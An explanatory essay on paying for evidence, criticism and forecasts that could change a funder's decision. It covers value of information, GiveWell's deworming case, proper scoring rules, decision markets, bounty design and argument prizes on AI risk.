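# Paying for evidence that changes a decision maker's mind

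## What evidence is worth to someone with a decision to make

A person or organisation facing a decision can pay others for arguments, findings or criticism that might change the decision. Some charitable funders offer prizes for finding mistakes in the analysis behind their grants, and some software companies pay strangers who report security holes. A regulator could similarly pay critics to attack a developer's case that an AI system is safe. The buyer can't inspect the evidence before ordering it, can't return it, and may find after paying that it doesn't affect the decision.

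The *decision maker* is the person or body that pays for the evidence and will act on it. The *judge* decides whether a submission has earned the payment, and is often the decision maker. Both start with some *credence* in the claim, meaning a degree of belief stated as a probability. The decision maker pays to bring that credence closer to the truth before committing money or granting permission.

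Four kinds of scheme pay for evidence that may change a decision maker's mind. An *argument prize* rewards reasoning that changes, or best informs, a judge's view on a stated question. A *bounty* is a standing offer to pay for each confirmed finding of a specified kind, such as an error in a spreadsheet. Under *paid criticism*, the decision maker hires particular people to look for faults. In the fourth scheme, two *advocates* argue opposite sides to the decision maker, and the one the decision favors earns a reward.

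These people may give the judge an argument or *verifiable evidence*. Verifiable evidence, such as a line of code that crashes whenever anyone runs it, is something its holder can withhold but cannot fake, because the judge can check it. An argument draws a conclusion from facts the judge may already have, and the judge can check it only by thinking it through, which takes time and sometimes goes wrong.

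### How evidence moves a credence

The standard rule for revising a credence is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 70% is odds of 7 to 3. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a foundation is 70% confident that the evidence behind a programme is sound, and an outside analyst then finds a coding error in the main study. The foundation estimates that 20% of sound studies and 40% of unsound ones contain an error like this. The likelihood ratio is 20/40, or one half, so the odds that the evidence is sound fall from 7:3 to 7:6, and the foundation's confidence falls to about 54%.

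Arguments are hard to fit into this scheme because an ideal Bayesian reasoner would learn nothing from them. She would already have drawn every conclusion that follows from what she knows. Arguments are worth paying for because no real person has drawn all those conclusions. One workable approach is to treat an objection as evidence and ask how likely a critic would have been to come up with one this good if the claim were true.

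### The value of information

A moved credence is not yet worth anything. What a decision maker wants is a better decision, and the *value of information* measures how much better the decision will turn out, on average, with the evidence than without it:

value of information = expected value of the best choice after the evidence − value of the best choice now

The idea dates from the late 1950s. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* recounts that Schlaifer, in 1959, defined the value of information as the expected monetary benefit of learning something before choosing. This definition suits a decision maker who cares only about the average monetary outcome. For people who dislike risk, later writers used the expected gain in utility, or the most that the person should pay for the information. Schlaifer's simpler definition is enough here.

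Say the foundation has $10m to give to one of two programmes. Programme A does 1.0 units of good per dollar, and everyone agrees on that. Programme B does 1.3 units per dollar if its evidence holds and 0.6 if it doesn't. The foundation thinks there is a 70% chance that it holds, so B's expected value is 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.09 units per dollar, and the foundation picks B.

How bad would the news have to be to change that? B falls level with A when 1.3p + 0.6(1 − p) = 1, which gives p = 57%. That is the decision threshold. A critique that takes the foundation from 70% to 60% may be correct, well written and painful to read, and it changes nothing: B is still worth 1.02 and still gets the money. The coding error, which took the credence to 54%, does flip the choice. (So would two independent critiques of the weaker sort. Either one alone leaves the credence at 60%, but together they bring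 it to 49%, so a critique that looks worthless by itself may be half of something valuable.)

Before any critic has reported, a foundation with perfect information would learn for certain whether B's evidence holds. There is a 70% chance that it does, in which case the foundation gives to B, as it would have anyway. In the other 30% of cases, it switches to A and gains 0.4 units on each of ten million dollars, which is $4m worth of good if a dollar spent on A counts as a dollar. The most that any evidence about B can be worth to the foundation for this decision is therefore 30% of $4m, or $1.2m.

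Real reviews miss some failures. If a review catches half of them and never raises a false alarm, it detects a failure 15% of the time and is worth 15% of $4m, or $0.6m. False alarms quickly reduce that value. If the same review also judges one in ten sound programmes to be failures, it raises a false alarm 7% of the time, and each time the foundation loses 0.3 units per dollar by abandoning a sound programme. The review is then worth $0.39m.

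All these figures are for a single grant. Evidence that will guide the same choice many times is worth correspondingly more. GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* gives the example of five coffee shops near an office. Trying all five makes sense for someone who will buy a cup every day for a year, but it makes very little sense for someone in town for a weekend.

### A critique and what it was worth

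GiveWell, a non-profit that researches charities and directs donations to them, is an unusually well-documented case. For years it recommended programmes that give children deworming pills, mostly because of one trial in Kenya whose participants seemed to earn more as adults. GiveWell modelled that benefit as lasting 40 years without declining.

In July 2022 Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant pointed out in the Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* that the economic benefit shrank by around 12% a year in the trial's follow-up data, and that accounting for this cut the total benefit by 60%. Their objection was purely an argument, since GiveWell already had the data.

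Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, replied that the critics were right about the problem but had overstated its size. They had started the decline from the average effect across all the follow-ups, but if the effect really declined, it would have been above average in the early years. The apparent decline could also be chance, because it rested on a few noisy estimates with overlapping margins of error. And GiveWell was already discounting the trial's result by 87% out of general scepticism, and would apply a smaller discount if the measured effect were smaller. Cohen's best guess was a cut of 10% to 30% in estimated cost-effectiveness. If GiveWell had made that change in 2019, when the latest follow-up came out, it would have recommended $2m to $8m less for deworming, out of $55m.

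In December 2022 GiveWell gave the institute $20,000, partly because the critique had helped prompt a public contest for more critiques. The critics had done the work before any prize existed, so the money can't have motivated them. At most, future critics learned from the payment that GiveWell pays for such work.

The Happier Lives Institute later added a note to its post accepting that GiveWell's higher starting point was reasonable, and that the reduction was more like 10–30% than the 60–70% it had first presented. In *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, Cohen put half the weight on a constant effect, with a total value of 0.115, and half on a declining one, with a total value of 0.093. The average is about 10% below GiveWell's earlier estimate, at the bottom of the Institute's revised range.

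Whether $20,000 was a good price depends on how much more good the money would do in its next best use than in deworming. The full $2m to $8m overstates what GiveWell stood to gain, because money spent on deworming would not have been wasted. In the $10m example, the coding error moves the whole $10m from B to A, but at a credence of 54% B is worth 0.977 per dollar against A's 1.0, so the expected gain is about $0.23m.

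A rough calculation for deworming assumes that GiveWell had been funding everything down to some minimum standard of cost-effectiveness. A 10% cut in estimated cost-effectiveness pushes only the grants just above that minimum below it. Each then falls short by between nothing and 10%, so perhaps 5% on average, and 5% of $2m is $100,000. At the other end of the range, a 30% cut means an average shortfall of about 15%, and 15% of $8m is $1.2m. On those assumptions, the critique would have been worth between five and sixty times the award, with the lower figure likelier given where the adjustment ended up.

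Even this estimate slightly overstates what the purchase was worth, because it counts grants that GiveWell had already made. A critique in 2022 could improve only later grants. GiveWell said that it couldn't yet tell how the adjustment would affect its deworming grants, and that its overall view of deworming hadn't changed much. Its estimates for individual programmes already ranged from −1 to 38.3 times the value of giving people cash, so a 10% cut could change funding decisions only for programmes near the funding threshold.

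GiveWell makes the same distinction when it buys research. Brown, Salisbury and Ball (2025) describe studies it funded that later affected tens, and in some cases hundreds, of millions of dollars in grants. But Dan Brown's slides on GiveWell's method, *How does research affect philanthropy?*, show how little of such a sum counts as gain. In his example, a $2m study has a 30% chance of moving $100m ($10m a year for ten years) from programmes 10 times as good as cash to one 11 times as good. Each dollar moved therefore gains one times the value of cash, not eleven. After adjusting for the 30% chance and for delay, he values the study at about as much as $2.4m of ordinary grants at the 10-times level, so it is only just worth buying for $2m.

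### When good news is worth paying for

In the two-programme example, only bad news about B had any value, because the foundation was going to fund B anyway. But if the credence had started at 50%, the foundation would have been funding A, and confirmation of B's evidence would have changed its mind. Good news also matters whenever a funder is deciding how much to give as well as which programme to fund. A funder that half believes in a programme tends to give it a small grant, and a convincing result can lead it to give a large one.

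Brown describes one trial that raised GiveWell's estimate of a programme and one that lowered it. GiveWell put $4m into a trial of New Incentives, which offers cash to encourage childhood vaccination in northern Nigeria. The effect on the share of children fully vaccinated was 1.7 times as large as GiveWell's previous best guess, and more than $100m in further grants followed. GiveWell also put $250,000 towards a trial of No Lean Season, a programme meant to help people migrate for seasonal work. The trial found no effect on migration in 2017 and a rise of 12 percentage points in 2018, compared with 22 to 40 points in earlier trials. The programme's estimated cost-effectiveness roughly halved and fell below GiveWell's threshold. Without the trial, GiveWell would probably have given the programme $5m a year.

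Both results look like obvious bargains only in hindsight, because a funder has to decide on a study before knowing how it will come out, and usually nothing changes. GiveWell's *London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine — RCT of Eyeglass Provision* (2024) gives the reasons for funding a trial of free glasses for working-age adults in India and Kenya. Existing studies put glasses at 11 to 15 times the value of cash, which was good enough for small grants. But those studies covered narrow groups of workers, such as tea pickers, and GiveWell didn't trust them enough to spend heavily.

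The spreadsheet behind that grant works like the foundation example, but in more detail. GiveWell gave a 54% to 70% chance, depending on how high its funding bar would be, that the trial would leave its spending unchanged, and it valued that outcome at zero. It split the remaining probability equally between good and bad results. About 30% of the trial's value comes from the possibility of funding glasses more heavily, and 70% from the possibility of funding them less. Bad results account for more of the value because GiveWell expected to spend a good deal on glasses anyway. In the middle scenario, a bad result would redirect $24m a year, while a good one would add only $10m. GiveWell then deducted 20% for the risk that misleading results would lead it to a worse decision. Anyone who pays for critiques should probably make a similar deduction.

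GiveWell made 18 grants in 2025, worth about $39m, specifically to get information for later funding decisions, according to its *Podcast Episode 26*.

### Asking in advance what would change a mind

The most useful evidence to pay for is evidence about a *crux*, a claim that would change the decision maker's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. People are not always good at naming their own cruxes and may be worse at guessing other people's.

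In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much the answers to nearer-term questions would change forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 specialists and three "superforecasters", people with strong records of accurate prediction. They asked each person for the probability of extinction, and for events in the coming decades that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would shift that probability a lot. The team turned the answers into 75 precisely worded forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters rated them, a selected few in depth. An interviewee whose suggestion became one of the most valuable questions stood to earn $1,000.

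For each question, the rater gives three probabilities: that the final outcome happens, that the indicator event happens, and that the final outcome happens if the indicator event does. From these the researchers compute how much the answer would reduce the rater's uncertainty on average, weighting each possible answer by its probability. This is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rater's beliefs after and before the answer. They report it as a percentage of the reduction that knowing the final outcome would give. An indicator event scores low if it would be shocking but almost certainly won't happen, or if it is likely but wouldn't change anyone's view.

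Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two public forecasting platforms. The best interview question overall, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and governments failing to respond effectively, scored 6.3%, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. But there were only eight raters, and they disagreed widely. Every question had at least one rater who would learn little or nothing from it. The scores also record how people expect to change their minds, and nobody will know whether they do until the questions resolve.

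One of the study's failures may be more useful to someone designing a prize than its main result. To save the specialists' time, the researchers asked colleagues who knew the specialists' views well to pick the questions that would matter to them. But the specialists' own ratings showed that these questions were no more informative than the rest. A decision maker who wants critics to focus on the right target should state it rather than leave critics to infer it.

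McCaslin and colleagues call their measure "value of information", but it differs from the quantity defined above because it doesn't involve a decision. In the foundation example, the review that catches half of all failures would remove 35% of the uncertainty about programme B and is worth $0.6m. A question that was equally likely to move the foundation's estimate to 60% or 80% would remove 4% of the uncertainty, enough to rank second among the study's leading questions. Yet it is worth nothing, because the foundation would fund B in either case. The interview method is good for finding candidate questions, but the decision maker still has to check each one against the threshold.

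### Counting the costs

The reward is the most visible cost and often the smallest, since someone also has to read the submissions. When GiveWell ran its contest, one researcher went through all 49 entries and logged 100 separate suggestions, and GiveWell then had to decide whether to pursue each one.

Reading closely takes effort to get information, so the same arithmetic applies to it. *Belief patterns with information processing* (Vaccari, 2024) models people who bet on which of two states of the world is true and receive 1 if they are right. Each gets a weak signal free and can pay to study a second one that is right 80% of the time. Someone who is 78% confident in one state after the first signal should pay at most 0.02 to see the second. Someone who is 39% confident in that state should pay up to 0.19, because the second signal is much more likely to change their bet. If no result could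 change someone's mind, they should pay nothing. This is a problem for prizes, because anyone who runs one while feeling sure of the answer has a rational reason to skim the entries.

Contests also use up the time of entrants who lose. Serious criticism is slow. SoGive's *Economic losers*, another outside critique of GiveWell's deworming estimate, took about 200 hours of research. Most such work in a contest goes unpaid, and a funder that exists to do good can't ignore the time these entrants lose.

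The following numbers for the foundation's case are invented but plausible. The foundation offers a $50,000 prize on programme B. Forty people enter and spend 50 hours each, which is $100,000 of work at $50 an hour. Reading the entries takes $12,000 of staff time, so the foundation spends $62,000 in total. If a successful contest is worth as much as the $0.6m review, the contest needs a bit more than a one in ten chance of success to pay for itself. For society as a whole, the prize is a transfer, and the costs are the entrants' work and the reading, which total $112,000. The contest then needs nearly a one in five chance of success. If the foundation had started with 95% credence in B's evidence, perfect information would have been worth only $0.2m, and the foundation would have done better to make the grant and skip the contest.

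## Choosing what triggers the payment

Once the foundation has decided that evidence about programme B is worth buying, it has to choose a *trigger*, the event that releases the $50,000 to a contributor. It could pay when the judge's credence changes, when the decision changes, when the judge confirms a finding regardless of which conclusion it supports, or when a later outcome proves the contributor right. Contributors will work towards whichever trigger the foundation picks, and some triggers make it profitable to leave the judge worse informed than before.

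### Paying for a moved credence

A decision maker could pay for the change in her confidence itself, but if she is well calibrated, so that her 70% predictions come true 70% of the time, she should expect the average change to be zero. For example, the review that catches half of all failures and never raises a false alarm has a 15% chance of lowering the foundation's confidence in B's evidence from 70% to zero. It has an 85% chance of finding nothing, which would raise that confidence to 82.4%. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is the original 70%.

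That balance holds for any evidence, and mathematicians call it the *martingale property*. Whitmeyer and Zhang's *Buying Opinions* (2023) builds it into a model of paid advice, in which the adviser may investigate however he likes, but his possible final credences must average out to his initial one. If a foundation expects a review to lower its credence to 60%, its credence should already be 60%.

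Contributors can't expect to raise or lower a calibrated judge's credence on average unless they choose which evidence to show. Suppose the judge's credence is 20% and a seller holds two items of evidence, with likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3. Disclosing only the first raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a credence of 43%. Disclosing both leaves the judge at 20%, which is the right credence given both items. A seller paid for each point of upward movement will disclose the first item and withhold the second.

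Paying for movement in either direction doesn't fix this. The seller can submit the first item in March and be paid for moving the judge up 23 points, then submit the second in April and be paid for moving her back down. The judge has paid for 46 points of movement and believes what she believed in February. Setting thresholds, as the Future Fund, a charitable funder, did for its 2022 prize on AI risk, doesn't remove the reason to hold evidence back either.

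### Paying when the decision changes

A funder could pay only when its choice changes, to avoid spending money on shifts in its estimate that don't affect the decision. The critique that took the foundation from 70% to 60% would earn nothing. The coding error, which took it to 54%, below the 57% threshold, would earn the full $50,000. Contributors would have a good reason to find the threshold and work on claims that could push the foundation across it.

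Critics would also lose interest in anything that supports the current plan. A critic who spends a month checking B's data and finds it sound earns nothing. One who finds an error and then learns that it doesn't matter gets paid only by leaving out the second finding. In effect, the foundation has hired an advocate for switching to A, and it will hear only that side unless somebody else earns as much for defending B.

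Decision triggers work better when the decision maker can check the recommendation well herself. Whitmeyer and Zhang mention baseball scouts, who get a bonus if a player they recommended makes the team, and headhunters, who get a fee if the firm hires their candidate. The club brings the player in and evaluates him before signing, so a scout gains little by recommending a bad player.

The bonus can also distort the decision, as Whitmeyer and Zhang note, because changing course costs the decision maker money. Without a bonus, the foundation should switch to A if its credence falls below 57.1%. On a $10m grant, a $50,000 bonus only lowers that threshold to 56.4%, but a $500,000 bonus lowers it to 50%. At a credence of 54%, switching would gain about $0.23m worth of good and cost $0.5m in bonus, so the foundation would keep funding B even though it believed A was better.

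### Paying on what later happens

The seller with two items could profit because the payment depended on the judge's opinion. If it depends instead on what happens, a misleading submission costs its author money. The usual tool is a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) defines a rule as *proper* if no other report gives you a higher expected score than your true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives you a lower one. Paying every forecaster $5 whatever they report is proper, but it gives nobody a reason to be accurate.

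Some reasonable-looking rules aren't proper. Suppose the foundation paid in proportion to the probability a forecaster had given to the actual outcome. Someone who believed an event had a 45% chance of happening would maximize their expected payment by reporting zero.

The *Brier score* avoids this by squaring the error. A forecaster who reports probability p gets a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the forecaster's real belief is q, the average penalty works out as

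(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is zero only if p equals q. So the forecaster does best by reporting honestly, at least when the forecast has no effect on the event.

To reward a change in the forecast, the judge pays the contributor the old forecast's penalty minus the new one's. Suppose the judge starts at 20% and a contributor moves the forecast to 45%. If the event happens, the penalty falls from 0.64 to 0.3025 and the contributor earns 0.3375. If it doesn't, the penalty rises from 0.04 to 0.2025 and the contributor loses 0.1625. On average, the contributor gains 0.0625 if the right probability is 45% and loses 0.0625 if it is 20%. The break-even probability is 32.5%, halfway between the two forecasts.

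The seller with two items now has no reason to hide one. He has seen both, so he knows the right figure is 20%, and moving the forecast to 43% would cost him 0.052 on average.

A *market scoring rule* extends this to many contributors. The sponsor posts an opening forecast, anyone may change it, and each person receives the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one before. The scores of the intermediate forecasts cancel in the total, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the opening forecast to the last one. With an opening forecast of 20% and a rate of $100,000 per unit of Brier score, the sponsor can lose at most $64,000, however many people take part.

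The incentive can fail in two ways. Chen and colleagues point out that someone who can move the forecast twice may mislead the others first and then be paid for correcting them. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) recounts a result by Witkowski and colleagues that a contest encourages exaggeration if it gives the whole prize to the best forecaster. A bold forecast that succeeds is more useful than an accurate one for finishing first out of forty.

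Before the economist Robin Hanson devised market scoring rules, he proposed a similar way to fund science, which he called an *information prize* (Hanson, 1993, *Patronizing Basic Research, Finding Consensus*). A patron pays for an automatic broker that trades claims on the answer to a question. Suppose each claim pays $1 if sea levels rise by more than a stated amount, and the broker offers 100 claims at each whole cent from 20 cents up. A researcher who concludes from her work that the chance is 45% buys everything priced from 20 to 44 cents, which is 2,500 claims for $800. She makes $1,700 if the sea rises that far and loses $800 if it doesn't. On average, she makes $325 if the true chance is 45% and loses $300 if it is 20%. With finer price steps, these payoffs become proportional to the Brier payments above.

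The patron doesn't have to know who is good at the research, which methods suit it or who contributed what. Researchers have reason to keep quiet until they have traded, but afterwards they want to publish, because convincing other people moves the price in their favor and lets them sell early. Hanson also suggested a way to save on judging. A patron with $10,000 for a prize can gamble it for a 1% chance of $1m. The patron then needs a judge only if the gamble wins, and can afford a careful one. Hanson saw gambling laws as the main obstacle, because most countries prohibited such trades.

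Outcome triggers require contributors to risk their own money, which many good critics can't do. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that if the adviser is indifferent to risk and the contract can make the adviser pay penalties, the decision maker can get any investigation she wants, honestly reported, for no more than the adviser's costs. Without penalties, she often has to pay more, especially for a thorough investigation.

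The outcome may also arrive too late to base the payment on. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025) considers a firm that asks a consultant whether a product will be profitable in the long run but has to pay him based on early sales. Almost any early signal will do, provided it carries some information about each possible outcome, but a noisy signal makes it more expensive to motivate the research. Suppose the product is equally likely to be profitable or unprofitable, and the firm pays a bonus if the consultant's prediction turns out right. Learning the answer for certain raises his chance of a bonus from 50% to 100%. If the bonus instead depends on early sales, and these correctly indicate long-run profitability only 70% of the time, learning the answer raises his chance from 50% to only 70%. The firm then has to offer two and a half times the bonus to motivate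 the same research.

"Self-resolving" markets, proposed for questions that nobody will settle, score forecasters against one another's forecasts. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that these markets reward honesty only if all the forecasters began with the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen since. People who disagree about an argument usually don't meet that condition.

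### When the forecast drives the decision

Outcomes are a more awkward trigger for the foundation because it will learn how well programme B works only if it funds B. If a critic persuades it to fund A instead, it will never be able to test the critic's forecast.

Hanson's *decision markets* have this weakness. Each option has its own market, and the decision maker picks the option with the best forecast and cancels the trades on the rest. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market puts the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but knows that the chance for solar is only 1/3. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she corrects solar but also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and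 she earns 1/9 on average for her correction. (Chen and colleagues give 2/9, because their version of the score is twice as large.) The company then makes the worse investment, and because it never tries wind, nobody finds out that she lied about it.

A lone expert can have the same motive with no earlier forecast to correct, because of the q(1 − q) term in the Brier formula. An honest forecaster gets an average penalty of 0.25 on a 50% event but only 0.19 on a 25% event. If one option has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%, the expert does best to say that the better option has a 20% chance. The decision maker then takes the worse option, which the expert has forecast honestly. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) recounts this example from Othman and Sandholm, along with their 2010 proof that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent the problem if the decision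 maker always takes the best-looking option.

Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker can give forecasters a reason to be accurate about every option if she chooses at random. She must give every option some chance of being chosen, and divide the score by the chosen option's chance. They compare her to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be marked, and questions less likely to be marked count for proportionally more, students have no reason to neglect any.

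Suppose the energy company follows the best forecast 95% of the time and takes the other option 5% of the time. The honest expert still expects 1/9, because her score is multiplied by 20 on the rare occasions when the company picks solar. If she lies about wind, she still expects 1/9 from solar but expects to lose 0.16 on wind, so lying leaves her worse off than saying nothing.

But one time in twenty the company knowingly makes the worse investment. The expert also gets nothing 95% of the time, and otherwise wins or loses 6.7. Making the random choice rarer helps the company but makes the expert's pay more variable. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking instead for forecasts of an observable proxy for each option's consequences, so that the payment no longer depends on the choice. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking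 a sufficiently bad option at random. A foundation's trustees, for example, would be very unlikely to give $10m to a programme they have just learned is useless.

It may be easier to give the expert a stake in the result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a decision maker who always follows the expert's recommendation. They show that the payment rules that work are those that give or sell the expert shares in the decision's outcome. An expert who holds shares wants the decision maker to choose the best option. If the decision maker offers shares at rising prices, the expert buys until the price reaches what they expect a share to be worth, which reveals how good a result they expect.

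The decision maker can reliably get only that expected value. If she also rewards the expert for predicting the details correctly, the expert will again favor options that are easy to predict. She also mustn't let the expert bet against the project, since someone who profits from a project's failure has a reason to recommend a bad one. And as Hudson points out, she has to be able to put a number on how good each outcome is, which is often difficult.

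Hudson, who is mainly concerned with AI forecasters, offers a way for the decision maker to keep ordinary scoring rules and still take the best option every time. She consults two or more experts and pays each one their own score minus the average of the others'. An expert then gains nothing by steering her towards a predictable option, because everyone's score rises together. She judges each option by the most favorable forecast anyone gives for it. In the 50% and 25% example, an expert who forecasts 20% for the better option while a rival truthfully forecasts 50% doesn't change her choice, and scores 0.09 less than the rival on average. The proof assumes that all the experts know the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption to make about people who enter a prize.

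Most of these repairs also assume that the experts don't care which option wins. Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, consider a city that asks experts about flood risk before deciding how much to spend on barriers. Some of the experts have ties to construction firms, and others own land that a barrier would make less valuable. No payment rule with a finite budget can guarantee that such experts won't distort the spending. In the simplest case, ignoring constants, the worst distortion is at least

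(total outside stake ÷ payment budget) × (slope² ÷ number of experts)

where the slope is how steeply spending rises with the experts' average forecast. Doubling the budget halves this minimum, while doubling the slope quadruples it. Wüthrich and colleagues found a scheme that comes close to the minimum by concentrating the payments where the decision is most sensitive to the forecasts. For the foundation, that would mean paying most for accuracy around 57%. Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), would compensate experts for whatever they lose when the decision goes against them, which works only if the decision maker knows how much that is.

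### Paying for confirmed findings

A judge can avoid waiting for outcomes by paying for evidence she can check now. If she pays the same whichever side a finding supports, contributors have no reason to hide what they find, though they still choose what to look for.

*Brave New Data* (Zou, 2026) works out the best way to pay for such findings. A decision maker must act without knowing which of two states is true, and a wrong decision costs 1. For example, a firm might be deciding whether to include a task in a test of AI systems, where the task is faulty in state 1 and sound in state 0. An expert has a private credence that the state is 1. The decision maker starts at 50% and considers every value of the expert's credence equally likely. The expert reports her credence, then chooses which state to look for proof of and how much effort to make, from 0 to 1. Effort q costs her kq²/2, so research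 costs more when k is higher. If she looks for proof of the true state, she finds it with probability q, and otherwise she finds nothing. She can withhold proof but can't fake it, and the decision maker can't fine her.

Her expected reward is the probability she assigns to the state, times her effort, times the payment for proving it. If the payments are equal, she therefore looks for proof of whatever she already believes. Her optimal effort is her probability times the payment, divided by k, up to a maximum of 1.

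The decision maker would rather she looked for proof of the unexpected state. Finding it always changes his decision, and failing to find it supports the decision he would have made anyway. Because proof of the expected state doesn't change his decision, a search for it can be useful only if she looks so hard that finding nothing gives him a reason to doubt that state.

Suppose the expert gives state 1, in which the task is faulty, a 20% chance, and k is 0.5. The firm offers 0.3 for proof of either state. The expert looks for proof that the task is sound, with effort 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.48. If she finds it, the firm includes the task, as it would have done without the search. She finds nothing 61.6% of the time, and the chance that the task is faulty then rises to 0.2/0.616, or 32.5%. That is still below half, so the firm includes the task anyway. It pays 0.115 on average for a search that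 could not have changed its decision.

If the firm raises both rewards to 0.5, her effort rises to 0.8. She now finds nothing only 36% of the time, and when that happens the chance of a fault is 0.2/0.36, or 55.6%. The firm then leaves the task out, so the search changes its decision. But the search is poor value, because the firm pays an average of 0.32 to reduce the risk of a wrong decision by 0.04, from 20% to 16%.

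If the decision maker knew how likely the expert thought a fault was, he could offer 0.5 only for proof that the task is faulty. She would search with effort 0.2 and find proof 4% of the time, which gives the same improvement of 0.04 for an average payment of 0.02, a sixteenth of the price. But he can learn what she believes only by asking her. An expert who was 80% sure of a fault would claim to think it unlikely and collect the reward for proof she expected to find. Zou shows that the decision maker can do no better than to post rewards that don't depend on what the expert says she believes, and to pay nothing when she finds nothing.

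Whether to reward proof of both states then depends on how costly the research is. Equal rewards are best up to a k of about 0.10, where a search at full effort costs a twentieth as much as a wrong decision. A payment of about 0.16 then makes the 20% expert search at full effort. She still looks for proof that the task is sound, as she expects it to be, but this no longer matters because if she finds none, the task must be faulty.

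Above that point, the decision maker does better to reward proof of one state only, even though he cares equally about both. Experts who expect the other state then have to look for evidence that would surprise them. At the crossover, switching to this scheme raises the reward from 0.161 to 0.185 but lowers the chance of paying it from 73% to 45%. Decisions become slightly less accurate, but the saving makes up for it.

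The best reward drops suddenly when k reaches about 0.28. From that point, experts who already strongly expect the rewarded state earn money for proof that can't change the decision, and a smaller reward limits this waste. In the example, where k is 0.5, the best reward is only about 0.07 and pays for very little research.

Zou's result is a reason to offer a bounty that pays only for errors when checking is expensive, even though such a bounty can look biased. The result doesn't show which side to reward, because the model's decision maker starts at 50%. The foundation starts at 70%, so it should probably pay for proof that B's evidence is unsound. The model also assumes that there is only one expert, who doesn't care about the decision, and that her evidence settles the question completely. Its fixed rewards give her no reason to lie about her credence, but also no reason to estimate it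 carefully, and the decision maker needs an honest report to interpret a failed search. Similarly, a bounty that attracts no claims is reassuring only if somebody competent has looked for errors.

### Matching the trigger to the question

| Kind of question | Trigger that suits it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Will something happen, whatever the decision maker does? | The later outcome, with a strictly proper scoring rule | Good critics can't afford losses; a winner-take-all prize encourages extreme forecasts |
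| What will happen long after the payment is due? | An early indicator of the outcome | The noisier the indicator, the larger the bonus has to be |
| Which option is best, when only the chosen one gets a test? | The later outcome, through shares in the result or by scoring experts against each other | Experts talk down options that are hard to predict |
| Is there a fault or fact that the judge can check now? | A confirmed finding, for either side if searching is cheap and for one side if it is costly | The decision maker pays for proof of what the expert already believed |
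| Is this candidate good enough, when the decision maker can run her own check? | The decision | Contributors hide evidence against their candidate; a large bonus sways the choice |
| Is an argument right, when no outcome or check will settle it? | The judge's credence | Contributors disclose only one side |

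## Running a prize for arguments

Some questions, such as how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, cannot be settled by a check or an early outcome. A funder paying for arguments about such a question needs someone to judge which ones deserve the money. Three charitable funders ran argument prizes in 2022 and 2023 and made different choices at nearly every stage.

The Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered by far the largest prizes. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) invited the public to change the fund's views on AI, which were guiding hundreds of millions of dollars of its giving. FTX went bankrupt less than two months later, before the fund had judged any entries. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, revived the idea with smaller prizes in *Announcing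 the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023). GiveWell's contest opened in September 2022, like the Future Fund's, but focused on something more concrete, mistakes in the spreadsheets GiveWell uses to compare programmes.

### Publishing the current view and its cruxes

Entrants need to know what the funder believes before they can try to change it. The Future Fund published three credences. It gave a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100, defining AGI roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. Assuming AGI arrived by 2070, it gave a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and either go extinct or lose most of its future potential. The numbers were Nick Beckstead's own, and he described them as fair betting odds.

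Beckstead also asked readers to predict why the contest might fail. Several said they didn't know his cruxes. One of them, Habryka, had started writing a case for higher risk but couldn't tell whether it addressed Beckstead's main uncertainties, since they had probably both read the same arguments. Beckstead pointed to a report in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a probability for each premise of an argument for AI catastrophe. He said he would probably update his view if someone showed that those probabilities should be much higher or lower. This gave entrants a narrower target, but they still couldn't tell from it which premise he was least sure of.

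A commenter called nostalgebraist questioned why an expert would spend weeks on an entry, given how earlier criticism had been received. Open Philanthropy had already commissioned expert reviews of several reports behind this way of thinking about AI. Some reviewers disagreed strongly, and one economist put the chance of explosive economic growth at about zero. Yet Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about the reviews, came away more convinced. The commenter suggested that the fund give an example of criticism that had changed its mind, or explain why these reviews hadn't.

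Tom Davidson, who wrote two of the reports, replied that he had published a response to every reviewer. He also thought nostalgebraist had made the reviews sound too negative, because several of the quoted passages objected to false precision without saying whether the estimates were too high or too low. He agreed that two of the economists gave much lower probabilities than he did. His reply shows that someone had read the critics carefully, but an outsider deciding whether to enter would still want to see a critic win.

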